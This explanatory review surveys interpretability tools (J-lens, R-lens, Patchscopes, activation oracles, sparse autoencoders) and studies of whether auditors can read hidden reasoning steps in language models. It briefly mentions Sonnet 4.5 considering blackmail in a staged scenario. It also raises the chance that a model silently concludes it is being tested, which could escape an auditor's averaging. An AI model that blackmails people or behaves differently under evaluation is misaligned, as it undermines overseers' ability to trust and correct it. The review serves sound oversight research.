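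The gap between the lenses depends on depth. In roughly the first third of Sonnet, no lens produced meaningful readouts. Between layers 38 and 58, the J-lens began to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. From about layer 62 the two increasingly agreed, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token. An auditor with only the logit lens can therefore still see much of the same content if it persists into the later layers.

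An auditor who doesn't know which word to look for would find the readouts harder to use. Ten tokens at each of the 25 layers the researchers sampled would make up to 250 entries for a single token position. Many would be irrelevant, which is one reason to have a second language model, called a judge model, interpret the lists.

Many entries also repeat each other, since a word, its plural and its translations can all score highly together. To reduce this repetition, Gurnee and colleagues search for a small set of J-lens vectors that together reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. They estimate that about 25 vectors are meaningfully active at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suspect that using output tokens inflates this number. They cite later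 analyses that found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and around six in total.

### Do the results hold on other models?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether J-lens vectors do what the formula predicts in 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. The experimenters added a word's J-lens vector to the activations about halfway up each model, then compared the scores of 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the models, the chosen word scored highest for 92% to 100% of the 300 words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth but 98.7% higher up. The vectors clearly influence what these models say, but this doesn't show that the models store their own intermediate conclusions along them.

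Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested this more directly on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and wrote new test sets suited to the model. The results for other languages and for misspelled words replicated. Scores on the evocative passages looked poor, but the team had counted only one answer per passage as correct, and relevant words ranked well above others in the examples they inspected. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda thinks this could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The two-hop result was ambiguous because Qwen's intermediates were hard to separate from its answers.

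*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a much worse result. The J-lens beat the logit lens at none of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In one run, it ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer listed and in the top nine only at the last. But this test scored the lenses on how highly they ranked the correct answer, whereas the J-lens is meant to find the intermediates that come before it. Even on Sonnet, where it was the best of the three at recovering intermediates, it was the worst at predicting the next token. The GPT-2 result is therefore little evidence of whether the J-lens can find a bridge entity, and models that small may have few intermediates to find.

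According to the same post, both lenses are affected by a constant term in GPT-2's output step that favours common words. The term has a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Removing it changed the ranks drastically. At the lowest layer, for example, the answer's rank under the logit lens went from 43 to 910. A common word may therefore rank high partly because it is common, so an auditor should compare its rank with its rank on unrelated prompts.

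*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues that the J-lens is noisy in early layers because errors build up as the Jacobian calculation moves down from the top of the model. The R-lens changes the backward pass to limit this. For instance, it treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, and wherever the model multiplies two branches together, it splits credit evenly between them. These changes add almost no computation and don't affect the model's output.

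The R-lens recovered more intermediates than the J-lens on all but the smallest models of each type tested, and its advantage grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens did not show it there at any layer. So on these models, some of the J-lens's noisy readouts at early layers come from activations that do contain readable content.

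However, an early "Japan" may not be a conclusion. Nanda describes how a model given "Michael Jordan" seems to retrieve much of its stored information about him immediately, including basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which fact will be needed. "Japan" might also appear on "sushi" whatever the question was. The R-lens makes it easier to see when information becomes available, but not whether the model later uses it.

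### Concepts that don't fit in one token

All the lenses described so far can return only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail in a staged scenario, the J-lens's top entries were the fragments "black" and "ext". On a question whose intermediate was photosynthesis, its best entry was "phot". A reader may guess the rest of these words, but the words for other concepts don't begin with such recognisable fragments.

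To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens. They took a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one, stopping just before the word would naturally appear. They ran Sonnet on the passages and averaged its activations at the final position to get a vector μ_w for each word w. The direction for the word is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

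where μ is the average over the other words. Subtracting it removes what all the passages have in common. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word is.

The template lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but it can return only concepts that someone has put on its list. The method also resembles a set of probes that detect whether the model is about to say a particular word, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

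A model's vocabulary can also limit what the J-lens shows. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear when Qwen read something ambiguous, such as a crossword clue or a line of verse that looked like prose. They suspect that models trained mainly on English have similar representations, but the J-lens can't show them without a matching token.

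### Features and sentences

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations without relying on the vocabulary. It uses a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It first calculates how active each feature is for an activation h, using f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then approximates h as W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalises both errors in this approximation and the use of many features at once.

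The features come without names, so people or another language model label each one by looking at the texts that activate it, and a label can be wrong or too broad. Training is also expensive because it requires a large collection of activations and a separate dictionary for each part of the model the auditor wants to read. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, but also many more unimportant ones.

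An attribution graph shows how such features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of sparse features, run the prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. For the Dallas question, a graph could show a "Dallas" feature contributing to a "Texas" feature, which contributes to the answer "Austin". This gives an auditor a proposed mechanism as well as a list of active features. But the substitute never matches the original model exactly, so part of the computation can be missing from the graph.

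Other tools use a language model to put the activation into words. With Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the auditor copies an activation into a separate run of the model, on a prompt designed to draw out the activation's content. The prompt might be several words, each repeated after an arrow, followed by a placeholder. The auditor replaces the placeholder's activation with the copied one and lets the model complete the pattern. The method needs no training, and the answer can be longer than one token.

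An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers record a model's activations on texts whose relevant properties they know, insert these activations into the oracle's input, and train the oracle to answer correctly. An auditor can then ask open questions, such as "What is the model planning?", that can't be answered directly from a ranked list.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question or labelled answers. One model describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues sketch a similar method, the oracle lens, which extends the template lens. They train it to propose phrases whose vectors add up to as much of the activation as possible.

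All of these sentence-writing tools can add conclusions that are not in the activation. Suppose the activation contains Dallas but nothing about its state, and the auditor asks an activation oracle which state it represents. The oracle may well answer "Texas" because it learned in its own training where Dallas is. In a Patchscopes run, the layers above the inserted activation could make the same inference. If the auditor is trying to establish that the original model had identified Texas, this answer would be a false positive, and its wording would not reveal the error. A partial check is to test the tool on activations from prompts that mention Dallas but have nothing to do with states, although the model may look up Texas automatically on those prompts too.

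Rebuilding an activation accurately from a description doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The model that does the rebuilding may rely on a few key words and ignore the rest, in which case training does little to discourage false details there. Nanda didn't trust natural-language autoencoders enough to be sure of the reference answers used in some of Anthropic's case studies. Agreement between these autoencoders and the J-lens is still some evidence for both, but he thinks it is weaker than agreement between fully independent methods, because both probably rely on the structure of the model's word representations.

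Nanda has similar reservations about the J-lens. He expects it to produce many false positives and would like more data on how often they occur. He recommends using it early in an investigation to suggest hypotheses, which the auditor then tests by other means. This approach seems right for the sentence-writing tools too.

| Tool | What the auditor needs in advance | Output | Multi-word concepts? | Cost | Characteristic error |
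|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The concept and labelled examples | One score | Yes | Low, apart from the labelling | Detects something that accompanies the concept |
| Entity recall score | The entity's name | One log-probability | First token only | Very low | Confuses names that start alike |
| Logit lens | Nothing | Ranked tokens | No | Very low | Gibberish in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | Nothing | Ranked tokens | No | Training a map for each layer | Skips to the answer |
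| J-lens | Nothing | Ranked tokens | Fragments only | Many backward passes, once per model | Noise in early layers; misses effects that vary with context |
| Template lens | A list of words or phrases | Ranked list entries | Yes, if listed | Writing and running passages for every entry | Shares some of the tuned lens's problems |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing, but the features need labels | Active features | Yes | High | Wrong labels and irrelevant features |
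| Attribution graph | A prompt and an output to explain | Network of features | Yes | High, plus analysis of each prompt | Leaves out what the substitute fails to reproduce |
| Patchscopes | A suitable prompt | Free text | Yes | One extra run per reading | Adds a step during the extra run |
| Activation oracle | A question | Free text | Yes | Training a language model | Answers from its own knowledge |
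| Natural-language autoencoder | Nothing | Free text | Yes | Training two language models | Plausible false details |

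## In two-hop factual questions, is the bridge entity readable, and does the model use it?

The bridge entity is often readable, and the model often uses it. But researchers have also read the bridge entity in many runs where the model answered incorrectly, and in some models it was readable as often in those runs as in runs with correct answers. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, reading "Texas" is therefore weak evidence that the model used Texas to reach "Austin". Interventions that replace the model's representation of Texas during the run give better evidence.

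### How often researchers can read the bridge

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 questions was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They calculated the entity recall score for Stevie Wonder at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Then they changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to him, either by changing the song to "Thriller" or by replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer as it reads, the original phrase should give the higher score.

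When the researchers changed the song, the original phrase gave the higher score at the best layer for 71% of questions in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When they changed the relation, the figures were 63% and 76%. Chance would give 50%. A higher score only means that the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder, became more likely. The name could still rank far down the list, so an auditor reading only the top ten words might see it in fewer than 78% of cases.

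The evidence for the second hop was weaker. To test whether the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother, the researchers calculated which small change to the activation would most quickly raise the model's recall score for him. They then checked whether that change made the model's predictions more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of questions in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B and 61% in the 70B, where chance is again 50%. By this measure, larger models were no better at using the bridge entity, although they were better at identifying it.

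In the 7B model, 46% of questions passed both tests when the researchers changed the song, and 38% did when they changed the relation. Both rates are above the 25% expected by chance, but they give little reason to think that the model used the bridge more often on the questions where it had identified it. If 71% of questions passed one test and 64% passed the other, and the two results were unrelated, about 45% would pass both. These are rates for the best layers, so the comparison is rough.

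The averages also hide large differences between types of question. For questions asking for the president of the country with a particular national anthem, at the best layer in every model, the first test succeeded at least 92% of the time when the anthem was changed, and the second at least 82% of the time. Yang and colleagues add that their method may miss some reasoning because they tested one layer at a time and looked for only one route to the answer.

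In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked whether a tool can name the bridge, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second run and has the model describe it. For each of six open models, they compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They removed questions with obvious shortcuts. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model answered Yoko Ono when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

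| Model | Bridge named when the answer was right | Bridge named when the answer was wrong | Wrong answers that some late-to-early patch repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% |

The two middle columns give the rates for readings taken at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the performer of Imagine". In three of the six models, the rates for right and wrong answers differ by three points or less, so decoding "John Lennon" from one of those models would tell an auditor almost nothing about whether it will answer correctly.

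These rates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because Biran and colleagues counted the bridge as found if any of three generated descriptions named it, for any layer they copied from or to. As with any Patchscopes reading, the second run may also have supplied the bridge itself. The rates could be too low because the tool misses information that is present. When a model answered correctly, the answer must have been present at the last token by the final layer, yet the researchers could decode it there in only 71% to 86% of cases.

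### Why the bridge may come too late

The bridge usually became readable in the early layers, at the end of its description. The answer became readable later, at the last token of the question. To use the bridge, the model has to move information about it from the earlier position to the last token. The researchers tested for this transfer in three ways. In one, they blocked the last token from attending to the earlier position across seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the model lost the answer. At least one of the three methods gave evidence of the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

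This suggested that the errors occur because the model identifies the bridge too late. For example, if it identifies John Lennon only at layer 12, but the information about his wife is stored in layers 5 to 10, it has already passed the layers it needs. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 12 on average when the answer was wrong, compared with layer 9 when it was right. The difference was smaller in the other models, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

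To test the idea, Biran and colleagues recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model another pass through the layers in between, much as GPT-6 Astra's looped design does by default. Depending on the model and the position, at least one patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

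A model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and the researchers counted an error as repaired if a patch between any pair worked. A few of these repairs may therefore be luck, and a patch chosen in advance would repair fewer errors. Timing also can't be the whole explanation, since Balesni and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B to store invented facts in the right order of layers didn't help it combine them. Still, the repairs suggest that many of these models had the information they needed but failed to combine it.

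### When the answer is readable first

If a model works through a question one step at a time, the bridge should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. For each question, they found the first layer where they could decode the first bridge at the end of the starting entity's name, and compared it with the first layer where they could decode the answer at the last token.

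For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at about layer 5 on average and the answer at about layer 10, which is consistent with step-by-step reasoning. For four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6. The order varied across individual questions. Among those where both could be decoded, the answer came strictly first in 37% of the two-hop questions, 46% of the three-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop questions.

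Some of this may be noise. Patchscopes can produce nearly random text from early layers, and random text often names well-known countries and cities, which are also common answers. Because the analysis records the first layer at which a name appears, one accidental match in an early layer can change the result. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The reversal remained, but with one version of this filter the average gap for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B shrank to less than a fifth of a layer. The trend with the number of hops is more convincing than the size of the gap.

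Liu and colleagues propose that models first retrieve many facts and then select among them. Early layers retrieve facts associated with the text so far, at several token positions at once. Some of these facts may concern the final answer before the model has selected a bridge entity. Attention in later layers then selects what the question needs. On this account, going from Dallas to Texas to Austin in order is only the most likely of several routes, and an early, tentative retrieval of Austin can influence the final answer.

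The researchers tested how much this early signal matters by corrupting activations and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, the weaker model, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting them at the starting entity, while in Llama 3 8B it did much less. So the stronger model seems to depend more on what it computes at the starting entity, which is closer to the step-by-step picture. The researchers say their interpretation of the early signal is still a hypothesis.

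A readout with "Texas" in the middle layers and "Austin" near the top gives an auditor poor evidence that the model derived Austin from Texas. The model may have had both words available early on, and the tool may just have detected them in that order. An early "Austin" is equally poor evidence that the model skipped Texas.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

An experimenter has to change the bridge entity to find out whether the model uses it. Removing it is a fairly weak test, because a damaged activation can lead to a wrong answer for many reasons. Replacing it with a different entity is more informative, because the experimenter can predict what the new answer should be.

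*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with J-lens vectors. Let v_s be the vector for "spider" and v_t the vector for "ant" at some layer, and let V be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. For an activation h, the researchers first compute

c = V†h

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The result, c, is a pair of numbers. They are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" that together come closest to reproducing h. Calculating them jointly matters because the vectors for two small animals probably overlap, and taking a separate inner product with each would count the shared part twice. The researchers then exchange the two numbers, an operation written σ, and put the result back:

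h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose activations have only three numbers, "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and h is (3, 0.5, 2). Then c is (3, 0.5), and swapping its entries gives (0.5, 3). Adding the difference, (−2.5, 2.5), to the first two numbers of h gives the new activation, (0.5, 3, 2). "Spider" is now weak and "ant" is strong. The third number, which stands for everything else in the activation, hasn't changed.

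When the researchers made this swap at every token position in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6, which is correct for an ant, even though the prompt still described a spider. General damage to the activations might have produced many other wrong answers instead.

### How often the answer follows the new bridge

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the real bridge. A swap succeeded if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened for 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, some of the difference between Haiku and the other two could be due to chance. The overall result is still strong, because a swap had to produce one specific answer, not just disturb the original.

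These successes have another possible explanation. The J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", because the two often go together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then remove some "8" and add some "6", which could change the answer without any later layer looking up how many legs an ant has.

To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly ("8" for "6") and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked in Sonnet. If the bridge swap worked only by carrying the answer along with it, both kinds should work at the same depth. In the successful trials, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, as one would expect if the model first uses the bridge and then computes the answer. So for most of these prompts, the bridge swap probably didn't work only by carrying the answer along.

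All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but researchers elsewhere have found similar effects with other methods. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that Li and colleagues had already decoded bridge entities with the logit lens and redirected answers by changing the decoded directions. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the representation of the bridge at the last token in two open models. For example, in a question about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. The answer changed to match the new bridge in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

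They also kept France and replaced the second relation, changing "official currency" to "capital", so the answer should have been Paris. This worked in only about 56% of cases in Llama and 55% in Qwen. These models therefore seem to represent the bridge in a way that lets experimenters swap it quite cleanly, but what the question asks about the bridge is harder to isolate. The success rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the prompts and methods differed.

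### Which part of the activation carries the bridge

A successful swap shows that the J-lens direction can change the answer. The model might also represent Texas in other directions that affect the answer just as much, and an auditor using the J-lens would not see them.

The researchers built a separate probe for each bridge entity. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues, with different questions about it, and subtracted the average over all the bridges. This gave a direction for China that didn't depend on the J-lens. They split the direction into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

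They then swapped bridges on 90 two-hop prompts, using either the J-space part or the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new bridge on 61% of prompts, about the same as the 60% they got by swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on only 28%.

Even that 28% may have depended on the J-space, because a later layer could read the new bridge from the remainder and write it into the J-space for the rest of the model to use. To block this route, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the bridge's J-space coordinates at their original values, and the success rate fell to 6%.

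This is good evidence that the J-space carries most of the bridge's influence in these questions. The last figure needs some care, though, because holding the coordinates at their original values blocks the route through the J-space but also keeps the original bridge active there. The model then receives China from one part of the activation and France from another. The result shows that the J-space usually determines the answer when the two conflict, which is slightly weaker than showing that the rest of the activation has no influence of its own.

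### How this compares with the Dallas graph

Anthropic had already studied the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", which combine with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers could also manipulate the Texas step, which gave them evidence for it beyond the graph.

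The graph shows how "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" are connected, while a J-lens readout might only list them. But someone has to build and interpret a graph for each prompt, whereas the same J-lens swap can be run on 50 prompts to get a success rate. An auditor could use the lens to find prompts that seem to depend on a suspicious concept, then build a graph for one or two of them.

Both methods point to the same kind of intermediate step, though they were used on different models and divide up the activation differently. That makes it less likely that the bridge entity is an artifact of either method.

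### When the bridge is there and the model doesn't use it

In the experiment with Spanish passages, for example, "Spanish" was readable whatever the task, but swapping it for "French" changed only some of Sonnet's answers. The full experiment covered eight passages and four kinds of task. When Sonnet had to name the language, or use it to answer another question, its answer followed the swap on essentially every trial. It gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. The swap had almost no effect when Sonnet had to continue the passage or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Sonnet still detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted into the Spanish passage.

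*Verbalizable Representations* interprets this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. To name an author or a currency, the model must pass the language to whatever operation the question calls for, and the J-space seems to serve that purpose. Continuing a text in the same language was a constant part of the model's training, and the model can do it by other means, which may be quite simple. The swap covered the question's tokens, so Sonnet might have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words in the passage.

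In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues studied why models fail to use a newly edited fact in later reasoning, starting with the errors unedited models make on two-hop questions. As in the work by Biran and colleagues, the models could answer each half of these questions separately. Some errors depended on how the question described the bridge entity. For example, a model might fail to give the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship, but give the correct capital when the question described Russia another way. In other cases, the model failed to use the bridge however the question described it. Yao and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge and the answer at the last token.

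| How the model did | Bridge found, Llama 3 8B | Answer found, Llama 3 8B | Bridge found, Qwen 2.5 7B | Answer found, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 68% | 57% | 53% | 71% |
| Failed with this description of the bridge, succeeded with another | 60% | 23% | 64% | 39% |
| Failed with every description | 18% | 18% | 19% | 25% |

In the middle row, the bridge had reached the last token, where the model should have been able to use it, in around 60% of cases, but the correct answer seldom appeared. In Qwen, the bridge was easier to find in these failures than in the correct answers. An auditor who took the bridge's presence as a sign that Qwen had completed the reasoning would therefore have done worse than chance at telling these failures from correct answers.

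Yao and colleagues suspect that the bridge was present in these cases but too weak to trigger the second step. Back-patching, which should strengthen the bridge, corrected these errors more often than copying the activation from the end of the bridge's description to the last token. For the errors in the bottom row, copying usually worked better, which suggests the bridge had never reached the last token. The difference supports their explanation, although some of the bridges may have come from Patchscopes itself.

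It is possible to be misled in the other direction too. A model can reach the right answer with no readable bridge at all.

### What a failed swap means

In Sonnet and Opus, 30% of the two-hop swaps failed. A swap can fail for several reasons even when the model uses the bridge, so these failures don't show that the model didn't use it.

One possible explanation for the failures is that the swap was too weak. In a related experiment, the researchers used simple questions about a named item, such as the capital, language or continent of France, and replaced the item with another of the same kind. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At least 25 of the original failures therefore happened because the swap was too weak, not because the model ignored the concept.

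The J-lens vector might also be a poor match for the model's own representation. In the same experiment, swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly aligned with its J-lens vector. Countries were the most strongly aligned and swapped most reliably, while number words were weakly aligned and swapped poorly. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them in the J-space's general format but in directions that don't correspond to the tokens "three" or "four". The failed swaps don't distinguish between these explanations.

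A swap can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The model may not know the fact that the new bridge requires, such as the capital of the replacement country, and then it can't give the expected answer even if the swap works completely. Later layers may also recompute the original bridge from the prompt, which still contains "Dallas". And since a swap counts as a success only if the new answer ranks first, the researchers would record a failure even if that answer rose from thousandth place to second.

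A failed swap is more informative when the same swap succeeds on another task. In the passage-language experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" reliably changed the answer when Sonnet had to name an author, so the researchers knew that the vectors were suitable and the change was large enough. When the same swap left Sonnet's continuation in Spanish, they could reasonably conclude that the continuation didn't depend on that representation at the positions they had changed.

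An auditor testing a bridge entity could run the same kind of check. If replacing Texas with California doesn't change the model's answer to a question about the state's capital, the auditor can try the same replacement on a prompt that asks the model to name the state. If that answer doesn't change either, the problem may be with the swap, and the auditor has learned very little about how the model found the capital.

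## Can hidden steps be recovered when the auditor does not know them in advance?

In most studies of two-hop questions, the researchers already know which word to look for. Yang and colleagues, for example, calculated a score for Stevie Wonder because they had written a question about him. An auditor of a real model does not know the word in advance, and must decide which tokens in a ranked list, if any, are steps in the model's reasoning.

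Researchers have tried to recover hidden steps without knowing them in advance, both in ordinary models that compute while reading meaningless text and in models built to reason in vectors. They recovered most of the hidden steps in short arithmetic and trivia questions. But they gave their decoders a lot of information about what to expect, much of which an auditor wouldn't have.

### Working over dots

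In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) build on Greenblatt's finding that filler tokens make some models more accurate. Decoding requires access to the activations, so they used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt ends with a question, filler such as ten dots, and the word "Answer:". Five solved examples in the same format come before the question, and the instructions forbid any explanation. The text between question and answer is the same for every question, so an auditor who reads it learns nothing about the reasoning.

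| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3 accuracy without and with filler | Kimi K2 accuracy without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54%, 72% | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus atomic number of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
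| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Unlike the other tasks, the equations don't require the model to recall anything, because every hidden value follows from numbers in the prompt. The real prompts also define extra variables that don't affect the answer. Kimi K2 got an easier version, so its scores on this task aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.

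Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts when used as filler, although scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read. Attention patterns in DeepSeek V3 support this. With filler in the prompt, the filler positions attended to the question, and the answer position attended much less to the question and more to the filler.

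Filler did little for one large model, Qwen 3 480B, which gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. But it did help Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that its developer trained to reason in writing. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed that writing, filler raised the model's accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. After seeing examples, the model also wrote the requested filler itself in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with dots and to 46% with counting.

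### From activations to a list of fifty tokens

Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline to find out what the models were computing without training or labelled examples. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of each model's layers, where the lens is more reliable.

Many of the most probable tokens have nothing to do with the question. The word "filler", for example, appears in every prompt. The pipeline therefore subtracts an average from each reading:

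score(w) = p(w) − p̄(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at one layer and position for the current prompt, and p̄(w) is its average at the same layer and position over all prompts in the set. Suppose "filler" has a probability of 20% on this prompt and 19% on average, while "93" has 8% on this prompt and 1% on average. "Filler" scores 0.01 and "93" scores 0.07, so "93" now ranks higher.

The pipeline keeps the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position, adds up each token's scores across all layers and positions, and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. A token can make the final list by scoring high in a few places or lower in many.

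A judge model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reads the list. The judge is told that the tokens are hints about what another model was thinking, and is asked for a best guess and up to ten alternatives. It does not see the question or the other model's answer.

One list from Brauer and colleagues begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese expression for "number five", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". A reader who knows some chemistry can work out that the two elements are probably boron, number 5, and neptunium, number 93. Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may be a trace of the answer.

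Subtracting the average raised recovery of both numbers from 74% to 82% for Sonnet on two-fact addition with ten dots. But it can also remove useful tokens. When the filler was a counting sequence, digits were common in every reading, and the share of cases in which Haiku's top ten guesses included both numbers fell from 91% to 79% with subtraction.

This could be a serious problem in an audit. If a model silently concluded "this is a test" on every prompt in an evaluation, the average would include that conclusion and the subtraction would remove it. The auditor would have to average over prompts on which the model does not reach that conclusion, and might not know which prompts those are.

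### How often the pipeline found the hidden values

A hidden value counts as recovered if it is among the top two candidates. For two-fact addition, the top two must be exactly the two atomic numbers.

| Task and model | No judge | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
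| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

For these figures, Brauer and colleagues counted only questions that the models answered correctly, because a correct answer gives some assurance that the model computed the expected values. But DeepSeek V3 answered only about a quarter of the two-fact questions correctly, so its 82.3% describes a minority of its runs. An auditor often can't tell which answers are correct, and so can't apply the same restriction.

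When there is only one hidden value, counting the top two candidates gives the method a second guess. With a single guess, recovery on the one-fact task falls to 63% without a judge and 84% with Sonnet as the judge. On the equations, it falls to 55% without a judge.

When the pipeline ranks the wrong number first on the equations, that number is usually another step in the same calculation. In the example from the table of tasks, the steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and the researchers scored the pipeline on whether it found the target, 79. When the target wasn't ranked first, the next step, here 158, was ranked first in 67% of cases. An auditor who read 158 would have found a real step in the calculation but wouldn't know which one. The number copied from the prompt, here 50, was in the top two only 2% of the time, so on this task the pipeline mostly returned values the model had computed.

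Copying was more of a problem on one-fact addition. When the pipeline's top two did not include the recalled fact, the top number was often the one the question asked the model to add, such as the 93 in the Mozart example.

A more elaborate lens would not have helped much. The researchers fitted a J-lens to DeepSeek V3 and used it on the two-fact questions with ten dots. For each fact and for their sum, the J-lens and the logit lens worked best at the same layer and position, where their success rates were within two points.

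### What the judge adds

Sonnet more than doubles the recovery rate on DeepSeek's two-fact questions. It could do this by picking out evidence in the list or by supplying the numbers from its own knowledge. Brauer and colleagues ran three controls to distinguish these explanations.

In the first check, the judge received the list from a different question but was still scored against the original question's values. Its success rate fell to around 1%, so it hadn't just been guessing numbers common in this kind of task.

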